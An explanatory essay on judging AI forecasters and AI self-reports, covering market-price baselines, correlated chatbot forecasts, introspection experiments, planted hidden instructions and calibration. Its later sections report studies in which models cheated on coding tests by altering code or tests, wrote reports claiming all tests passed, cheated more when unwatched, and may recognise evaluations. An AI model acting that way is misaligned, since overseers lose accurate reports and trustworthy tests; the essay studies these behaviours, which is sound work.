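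Dominus describes the 442 entries as worse than the price they were shown, but the test compared them with the price on the day the forecasts were due, which was ten days newer and had a Brier score about 0.008 better. Some of the 442 may have matched or beaten the price they were shown, so the number that did worse than it is probably lower. Even after a rough adjustment for this difference, Cassi's system falls short of the level that a single winner among 527 would need.

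The table, based on Dominus's figures, shows what a copier would score on ForecastBench's published scale, 100 × (1 − √Brier score). Higher scores are better.

| Forecaster | Score on market questions |
|---|---|
| Always says 50% | 50.0 |
| Institute's own test models, no price shown | 51.5 |
| The same models, price shown | 68.1 |
| Copies the price shown | 70.9 |
| Copies the price on the due date | 72.3 |
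| Superforecasters' median | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

The Institute's test models did only slightly better than someone who always says 50% when they weren't shown a market price. They did far better when they were shown one, but would have scored higher still if they had simply copied it. Of the 273 entries on the public leaderboard, 204 scored no higher than a forecaster who copied the price shown.

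A close match with the price doesn't prove copying. Half the market questions had a price within five points of 0% or 100%, and two competent forecasters will agree on those. Human forecasters also saw the prices, and one superforecaster wrote that the current 36% seemed about right. The near-certain questions also make perfect records easy to get. If the prices are accurate, a program that copies them on ten unrelated questions of this kind has at least about a 60% chance of getting all ten right.

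The Institute's posts confirm three parts of the analysis: the number of market questions, the p-values from July and the age of the human forecasts. The published scores follow from the formula. The counts of 527 and 442 are Dominus's own and deserve more caution, but the main recommendation, to show on the leaderboard what a copier would score, doesn't depend on them. Paleka and colleagues had already made a similar proposal, to give every system the market price and measure how much the system adds.

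### A human standard from July 2024

Good Judgment's main objection to the July announcement is that AI systems keep improving, while the human forecasts they are compared with all date from a single exercise in July 2024. In that exercise, the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers, whereas they normally work in teams and revise often. Good Judgment also objects to the questions, such as whether Lionel Messi would outscore Cristiano Ronaldo at the World Cup, which counted as a market question though anyone could treat it as a sports statistics question.

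The Forecasting Research Institute had acknowledged that the data were old, and it claimed only parity on ForecastBench. The comparison also favours the humans in one respect. A reader of the Institute's earlier post objected that it compared the median of a crowd of superforecasters with single AI models, although a crowd's median is usually more accurate than most of its members. The objection applies less to Cassi's system, which combines several models.

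The two sides also answered different questions. By August 2026, 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had resolved, and no AI entry had answered any of them, so each side has to be compared with the market instead. The superforecasters beat the market's Brier score by 0.017 on their questions, and Cassi's system beat it by 0.022 on its own. The comparison is fair only if the market was equally hard to beat both times. If traders have improved since 2024, perhaps by using AI, the superforecasters had the easier task.

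The two sides' leads over the market differ by only 0.005, and Dominus's confidence intervals imply a standard error of about 0.012 for that difference. For a one-sided 5% test to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference, one side would need a true advantage of about 0.031, which is more than either side's lead over the market. The test was therefore likely to find "no significant difference" on the market questions even if one side was clearly better.

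Comparing published scores from different dates can also be misleading. The superforecasters' score on market questions fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts and their lead over the market had not changed. The scale depends on the difficulty of all the market questions so far, and the newer ones were harder.

Good Judgment offers two pieces of evidence that humans still have an edge over prices. It describes a *Financial Times* backtest on US interest-rate decisions in which an AI system only matched the market. The system's explanation for one forecast was that it had relied heavily on market-based trackers. Superforecasters reportedly did better than the market. For instance, they held at 100% before a rate cut in September 2025, while the market was in the low 90s. That one decision favours them by a Bayes factor of only about 1.1.

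Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports Brier scores of 0.086 for superforecasters and 0.101 for Polymarket on 16 races, assuming the Democrats won Alaska, and a wider gap if they lost it. But in Iowa, Ohio and Michigan, where the superforecasters' advantage was clearest, they had simply given the Democrats a higher chance than the market did, and the Democrats did very well everywhere. The 16 races are therefore much weaker evidence of skill than 16 unrelated questions would be.

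### When AI forecasters agree

In *I Asked Ten AIs to Call the Midterms*, Wheeler (2026) put the same questions to ten chatbots, including Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Mistral, two weeks before the midterms. He told them to read the polls, the betting markets and his own election model before answering. All ten predicted that the Democrats would win both the House and the Senate. When he took the polls away, six predicted that the Republicans would keep the Senate.

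The unanimous calls were right. The Democrats won about 255 seats in the House, according to *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats* (Mesa, 2026). But it would be a mistake to count the Senate answers as ten correct calls. If the chatbots all repeated the same forecasts, they were bound to be right or wrong together. Wheeler describes the result as one opinion in ten costumes, and the effective number of questions is close to one.

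The experiment shows that the chatbots agreed because of the material Wheeler supplied, so a reader who had already seen the polls learned little from them. It doesn't show that they merely copied, because ten competent analysts who read the same strong evidence should also agree, and without evidence they should be unsure. Wheeler also demanded a definite answer, so a chatbot that put the Democrats' chances at 49% would have given the same reply as one that put them at 5%. Asking for probabilities would have shown whether the six chatbots really disagreed with the four.

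Agreement between forecasters can be mistaken for confirmation. Astral Codex Ten asked two AI systems how likely it was that the rate of colds and similar infections in the United States would halve by 2040. They gave 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. The close match is some evidence against careless errors, but all three could draw on the same public information, and nobody will know the answer until 2040.

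Forecasters who share a blind spot make the same mistakes. Alexander reports that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, by the end of the year, and it did. Their agreement did not prevent the error, because whatever made AI progress hard to foresee affected both humans and AI.

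Adding systems to a team helps only if they bring new information and are good enough. In the summer 2026 Metaculus season, a team of the ten best bots nearly tied with the professionals, while a team of all 274 bots lost by 12 points per question.

### From $35 to $2 million

The founder of an AI forecasting company told Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, that his system had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. Alexander believed him but published no account records. He also describes the gain as 100,000-fold, although those amounts imply about 57,000-fold.

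Trading profits have one big advantage over a hit rate, because a trader earns nothing on average by betting on things everyone knows. Profits work like the e-values described earlier. If Kalshi's prices were right, every bet would break even on average before fees, and the chance of ever turning $35 into $2 million would be at most 35 in 2 million, or 1 in 57,000. This limit holds however the trader chose the bets and however closely they were linked. Luck would therefore be a very poor explanation if the trader had been named in advance.

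Nobody singled out this trader in advance. If 100,000 people each started with $35 and gambled boldly at fair prices, one or two might reach $2 million, and we would hear about those. Few gamblers would keep risking nearly everything, so the true number would be lower. A large field of traders considerably weakens the evidence against luck, but doesn't make luck the obvious explanation.

The starting sum matters more. If the account had opened with $1,000 and fallen to $35 before its run of success, the limit would be 1 in 2,000. If the founder had also added $500,000 along the way, the profit would be less than four times the money put in, which is good but not astonishing.

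The claim is at least arithmetically possible for a skilled system. Suppose it finds contracts priced at 50 cents that have a 55% chance of paying a dollar. If it stakes a tenth of its money each time, the fraction that gives the fastest long-run growth, it needs about 2,200 bets to grow its money 57,000-fold. But the last stakes would then be near $200,000, and Alexander notes that a human trader can often put in only a few thousand dollars before the price corrects. With stakes of $5,000, the system would earn an average of $500 a bet and would need 4,000 bets to make $2 million. That is about 130 bets a week, and Alexander says AI systems can bet on hundreds of markets every week.

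Profits on that scale would show that the prices were wrong when the system traded, but not that it forecasts better than people. A program can make money by reacting to news a minute before anyone else, or by buying and selling the same contract at slightly different prices. Alexander lists speed and diligence among the likely reasons bots make so much money without clearly beating the best humans in contests.

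An evaluator would need to see the following.

| Evidence | What it would settle |
|---|---|
| Kalshi's own statements for every account the company used, with all deposits and withdrawals | Whether $35 was really the whole stake |
| A list of the other strategies and accounts the company tried | How many chances luck had |
| Every bet, with its time, price and size, beside the probability the system gave beforehand | Whether the profit came from forecasting or from speed |
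| Profits grouped by event | Whether a few linked bets made most of the money |
| Results from a start date announced in public | Whether the advantage persists |

The last item may be impossible to supply in this case. When Alexander asked the founder whether he could repeat the feat, the founder said no, because his AI had already taken the easy money and rivals with similar systems were now competing for the rest. Even a genuine record is therefore a poor guide to future profits here.

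The company is Preseen. Its bot came third in the spring Metaculus Cup but did poorly in the summer one. It also won a Metaculus contest on financial questions, ahead of all the human entrants. These results are much less dramatic than the trading story, but they are better evidence of how well the system forecasts because other people chose the questions and kept the scores.

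## AI self-reports: when a system is always right about itself

An election result shows whether an AI system's forecast was right, but there may be no independent way to check what the system says about itself. A chatbot may report that it doesn't know something, that it ran every test, that it would refuse an illegal order or that it has no secret instructions. Such self-reports can be correct every time even if the system never observes itself.

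### What makes a self-report correct

How to check a self-report depends on what it is about.

| Subject | Example | When it is correct | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the system knows | "I'm 80% sure I can solve this" | It solves about 80% of such problems | An answer key, or a proof that others can verify |
| What it did | "I ran the tests and changed nothing else" | The claim matches its actions and leaves out nothing important | A complete log; none for most claims about motives |
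| What it will do | "I would refuse that order" | It refuses when the order comes | Staging the situation; none if nobody can stage it |
| What state it is in | "I have no hidden instructions" | The state is as described | The text it received, or a state that researchers created; none for feelings |

*Position* (2026), a paper on training models to describe themselves consistently, points out that a model can't grade its own stated confidence, because that takes a source of truth outside the model. A log can show that a system deleted a file, but not why. Some systems write out their reasoning before they act, which helps, but that text is another self-report. A system could describe its feelings the same way for years without building a record of being right, because nobody can compare the descriptions with the feelings.

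### Why a perfect record is easy to get

An AI system that predicts it will answer in French can make the prediction come true by answering in French, whereas a weather forecaster can't make it rain. Suppose a system makes ten predictions about its own behaviour, gives each an 80% chance of being right, and gets all ten right. If it has no influence over the outcomes and 80% is accurate, the chance of a perfect record is 11%. If it remembers its predictions and makes five of them come true, only the other five are uncertain, and the chance rises to 33%. If it makes all ten come true, a perfect record is certain.

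This kind of control can be valuable, since people also rely on those who keep their promises. But a fulfilled prediction shows how the system behaves after making one, and most conversations don't begin with a prediction. Experimenters can avoid this problem by asking for the prediction in one session and observing the behaviour in another, where the system has no memory of the prediction.

Training can also supply an answer that is always right. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, describes a model that correctly calls itself a transformer, the standard design for language models, because its developers trained it to. It would give the same answer whether or not it could inspect its own design. Lindsey therefore credits a model with introspection only if its report is accurate and would have been different had the internal state been different.

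Asking a system a hundred differently worded questions about its honesty may test one learned habit a hundred times. Ozer, Demir and Akbas (2026), in *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence*, found a similar pattern in behaviour. They gave 44 versions of AI models the same 60 programming episodes. In each one, an automatic test contradicted the instructions, so the model could pass every test only by breaking the rules. Differences between versions explained 44% of the variation in cheating, while the task and the pressure on the model explained 5%.

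If we treat that 44% as the correlation r between episodes, then for a claim about AI models in general, the effective number of questions in one version's 60 episodes is only about two. The 60 episodes are much better evidence about that version, but only on tasks like these.

### Twenty correct denials

Companies that build chatbots often give them instructions that users can't see. Suppose a tester asks a system in 20 separate sessions whether it has any hidden instructions. It says no every time, and none of the sessions had any.

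When the correct answer is no in all 20 sessions, a system that really checks, and is right 90% of the time, has a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of a perfect record. A system that always says no is certain to have one. The perfect record favours the fixed answer by about 8 to 1. If the two explanations were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the system really checks falls to 11%. A single false alarm would have been better evidence of checking, because a system that checks has a 27% chance of raising exactly one in 20 sessions, and a system that always says no never raises any.

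Now suppose the tester picks 10 of the 20 sessions at random and plants harmless instructions in them, such as to recommend a certain brand of coffee.

| System | Chance of 20 correct answers, none planted | Chance of 20 correct answers, ten planted |
|---|---|---|
| Checks, and is right 90% of the time | 12% | 12% |
| Always denies | 100% | 0 |
| Denies 90% of the time without checking | 12% | 1 in 29 billion |
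| Answers by flipping a coin | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |

If the tester never plants anything, no number of sessions can distinguish a system that checks with 90% accuracy from one that denies at random 90% of the time. With ten planted sessions, 20 correct answers rule out a system that always denies and make both kinds of guessing extremely unlikely.

After ten planted sessions without an error, the system could still be missing as many as 26% of instructions, by the exact version of the rule of three. It might also report an instruction about coffee but deny one that tells it to keep quiet, so the tester should plant some instructions that demand secrecy.

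Twenty correct answers wouldn't demonstrate introspection either, because the hidden instructions are part of the text the chatbot reads, and another model given the same text could answer just as well. This doesn't matter to a user who only wants to know whether the chatbot has hidden instructions.

### Predicting its own behaviour

One way to test whether a model has special knowledge of itself is to compare its predictions about its own behaviour with an outside observer's. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on facts about its own answers, such as whether its reply to a prompt would be an even number or what the reply's second character would be. They then trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on the same kind of facts about Llama. On new tasks, Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 31.8%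 of the time. When they swapped the roles, GPT-4o was right about itself 49.4% of the time and Llama was right about GPT-4o 36.6% of the time. Greater general ability can't explain both results, because each model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did.

Binder and colleagues also tested whether the predictions were fixed answers. They changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on another model's replies, without giving it any new examples of self-prediction. Its predictions then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7%, so the predictions had at least partly followed the change.

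The advantage held only in simple cases. When models predicted features of longer outputs, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write, they did no better than guessing the most common answer. In predicting whether Llama would abandon an answer after a user asked "Are you sure?", Llama was right 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%.

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) ran a broader test with 12 model set-ups and nine sets of situations, including opportunities to lie, flatter or misuse a tool. They measured how often each model misbehaved in different situations and compared those rates with various predictions. The table shows the average correlations, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relation.

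| Source of the prediction | Correlation with actual behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model, asked about itself from a description | 0.04 |
| The model, asked about AI agents in general from a description | 0.16 |
| The model, asked about itself and shown the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, asked about AI agents in general and shown the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, given the same questions | 0.35 |
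| Other models' actual behaviour | 0.53 |

A model gets no credit for always giving the same answer when its predictions are scored by correlation. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, predicted that it would give in to pushback 0% of the time in every academic subject, so its predictions didn't help identify the subjects where it did. If it rarely gave in, the same answer could still have had a high hit rate. From a description alone, the models also predicted harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points less often for themselves than for AI agents in general.

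The two studies can be reconciled because they asked models about different things. Binder and colleagues asked about one short reply, which a model may be able to work out internally before answering. Blandfort and Pawar asked about rates across many situations, and they suggest that no single run of the model contains such a rate. They also trained four models on records of the models' own behaviour. This improved some narrow predictions but also changed the behaviour, so the models were partly describing how they had behaved before the training.

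A model that always says it will act honestly may not do so. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, gave seven models 200 workplace dilemmas each, with an honest option and a shortcut such as marking a failing test as skipped. Four of the models, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, never chose the shortcut. Each model then did 120 coding episodes with a contradictory test. Despite the four models' identical records on the dilemmas, the two Claude models never cheated, while GPT-5.6 cheated in 103 episodes and Kimi in 83.

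However, the dilemmas differed from the coding tasks, and the coding instructions conflicted. The model was told to follow the specification, but its work would be accepted only if every test passed. When Ozer and Nti added guidance that the specification took priority, none of the seven models cheated in 280 further episodes. Part of the gap between what the models said and what they did may therefore come from uncertainty about which rule mattered more.

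### Reporting its internal state

Researchers can plant a thought in a language model, much as a tester can plant an instruction. As the model processes text, it computes large sets of numbers called activations. In a study that Anthropic first published in 2025, Lindsey recorded the pattern of activations for a word, such as "bread", and added it to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation. In the prompt, Lindsey told the model that researchers might inject a thought and asked whether it noticed one.

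In 100 control trials with no injection, Claude Opus 4.1 never reported an injected thought. With an injection at the most effective strength and location, it noticed and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time, before it had written anything that could have given the concept away. Injections didn't make it more likely to say yes to unrelated questions, so a general tendency to agree doesn't explain the result.

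If Lindsey had run only the control trials, the model would have scored 100 out of 100, and so would a program that always answers "no". On an equal mix of control and injection trials, the model would be right about 60% of the time and the program 50%. The model's 60% is much less impressive than a perfect record, but it is better evidence of self-observation because it beats the program's score.

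Some of the model's responses also described how the thought felt or claimed an emotional reaction to it. Lindsey could not check these details and warns that they may be embellishments.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, question what the model detects. They repeated the experiment on open models, because outsiders can't inject anything into Claude, and added a "gaslight" condition, in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept but left its activations alone. Two models that had reproduced Claude's pattern, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, also labelled many of these trials as injections. Even when "manipulation of the prompt" was offered as an answer, the models couldn't tell prompt manipulation from injection, so they may have detected only that something was odd.

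This doesn't settle the matter for Claude. In another of Lindsey's experiments, Claude models could repeat a sentence accurately while naming a concept injected over it, so they were not just confusing thoughts with text. Singh and colleagues conclude only that success in the original test is not enough to establish introspection. They summarize *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) as arguing that models notice an anomaly but can't identify the injected concept.

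Outside observers can sometimes fully match a model's apparent self-knowledge. A model's temperature setting controls how randomly it chooses words. According to *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), a model that has just written a "crazy" sentence on request generally reports a high temperature, whatever the real setting, and another model can infer the temperature equally well by reading the sentence.

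A model that always denies an injection may still detect it. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found that an open model's answers denied an injection, but the probabilities it gave to possible answers reflected one. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites a study in which a small amount of extra training raised detection to as much as 95.5%, with no false alarms. But such training may teach a model this one skill without improving its self-knowledge in general.

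### Stated confidence

In August 2026, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open problems in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it thought it had at least an even chance of solving (*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, 2026). It also gave a probability for each. After the researchers removed problems that were unclear or already solved, 87 remained. The model's probabilities implied that it would solve about 54 of them, but it solved nine.

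Nine new theorems and counterexamples in three weeks is remarkable, but the model's estimates of its own success were badly off. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by assigning 50% to every problem, or the 0.093 by assigning 10%. Selection may explain part of the gap. If the estimates contained random errors, choosing problems rated above 50% would favor those the model had overrated.

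Its confidence was still somewhat useful for ranking the problems. It solved four of the 17 problems to which it had given a probability of at least 75%, and five of the other 70. In a random pair of one solved and one unsolved problem, the solved one had the higher probability about 71% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

With only nine successes, the standard error of that figure would be about ten points even if the problems were independent. Some were closely linked, since one argument solved two problems and another solved three. The researchers also didn't fix how much work the model did on each problem. If it did more work on the problems it rated most likely to be solved, its ranking was partly self-fulfilling.

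Models are not overconfident about everything. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) scored stated confidence on 200 multiple-choice questions, and two models had better Brier scores than the human tester. Newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones, so one version's good record does not reliably predict how well the next will be calibrated.

### Admitting misconduct

In OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025), researchers trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a separate report after its answer, stating whether it had followed its instructions. They rewarded the report only for honesty, and an admission never reduced the reward for the answer. In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the average probability that the model broke its instructions and failed to confess was 4.4%.

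That figure combines how often the model misbehaved with how often it then failed to confess. If it broke its instructions half the time, it failed to confess to about 9% of its violations. If it broke them 10% of the time, it failed to confess to 44%. A low rate of hidden misconduct may therefore mean that the model usually confesses or just that it rarely misbehaves.

OpenAI attributes nearly all the missed confessions to confusion, such as when the model didn't realize it had made a mistake. This is reassuring about deceit, but the method is still limited, because rewarding honesty can't make a model report an error it hasn't noticed.

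Models without this training disclosed less about their cheating in the experiments by Ozer and Nti. Five of the seven models cheated, in 467 episodes in total. In 97% of these episodes, the model identified the conflict between the test and the specification in its written reasoning, but only 30% of the final reports explained it clearly. That share was 84% for Kimi and zero for Gemini 3.6 Flash, which cheated in all 120 of its episodes.

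Many of the other reports said that all the tests had passed. That was true, because the model had altered the code or the tests until they did. An evaluator who looked only for false sentences could have given such a model a perfect record for honesty.

### When a system may recognize a test

Evaluators can also ignore what a system says and give it chances to misbehave. A system that passes 100 such tests looks safe, and by the rule of three its rate of misconduct in tests of that kind is probably below 3%. But *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) points out that behaviour in tests may be a poor guide to behaviour in ordinary use if the model responds to signs that it is being tested.

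Suppose a system recognizes 90% of its tests and always behaves well in those. If it treats ordinary use like the 10% it doesn't recognize, a 3% rate of misconduct across all the tests means a 30% rate in ordinary use. If it recognizes every test, its clean record is consistent with any rate of misconduct in ordinary use.

Models have at least some of the information they would need to recognize a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* used a simple classifier to read the activations of six open models. For each model, the classifier ranked a random test prompt as more likely to be a test than a random ordinary prompt more than 70% of the time. This is far from perfect recognition, and a model may carry information that never affects its behavior.

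The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognize a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one study that found changing models' awareness of being tested shifted their behaviour, in directions that varied between models. It cites another that found adding or removing remarks about being tested had at most a small effect on the answers. A model can recognize a test without mentioning it, so evaluators can't rule out recognition by searching its written reasoning. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognize the evaluation.

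A clean record shows that the system can behave well in situations like the tests, and it is strong evidence against frequent misconduct that doesn't depend on whether the system is being watched. It is weak evidence of how a system behaves when it believes nobody is checking. In Ozer and Nti's coding tasks, Kimi cheated in 57 of 60 episodes when nobody mentioned an auditor and in 26 of 60 when it was told that a human would review every change. Telling DeepSeek and Qwen the same thing made no clear difference, so evaluators have to measure the effect separately for each system.

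Researchers can check whether recognizing a test changes a system's behavior by comparing obvious tests with realistic ones. If the rate of misconduct is the same in both, recognition probably matters little. Tests taken from real use and indistinguishable from it would be better still, because 100 clean results would then support an upper limit of about 3% on the rate of misconduct in ordinary use as well as in tests.

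### When consistent self-reports are informative

An honest system without hidden instructions should deny having them every time. The 20 denials in the example were all true, even though they were evidence that the system wasn't checking. If someone has verified a fixed answer, users can rely on it as long as the system and its circumstances stay the same.

A long run of identical answers also makes an exception more informative. After 100 control trials without a false alarm, the false-alarm rate is probably below 3%. Since Claude Opus 4.1 noticed about 20% of injections, a report of an injected thought is at least six or seven times as likely with an injection as without one. A denial is much weaker evidence. If the model denied the other 80%, a denial is only 1.25 times as likely without an injection as with one.

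The wording of the question matters, however. When Lindsey asked the vaguer question "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", the model said yes 42% of the time after an injection and 20% of the time without one, so a yes was only about twice as likely with an injection.

A system's report can be useful even if the system has no special self-knowledge. When Kimi explained that a test contradicted the specification, a user could open both files and see the problem, whether Kimi had examined its own motives or just reread the code. A user can't do this with a bare assurance that nothing went wrong, because it doesn't point to anything to check.

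A consistent record is evidence of self-observation only if we know that the truth varied between sessions and that the answers varied with it. Somebody other than the system must know the truth, and the wording of the question must not give it away. To show that it knows itself better than outsiders do, the system must also answer more accurately than another model with the same information.

The record should come from the version now in use. Ozer and colleagues found that in several model families a new version cheated far less than the one before it, so a self-description that was accurate for the old version can be wrong for the new one. Reports about feelings can't meet these conditions yet, because nobody knows how to plant a feeling and confirm that it is there.
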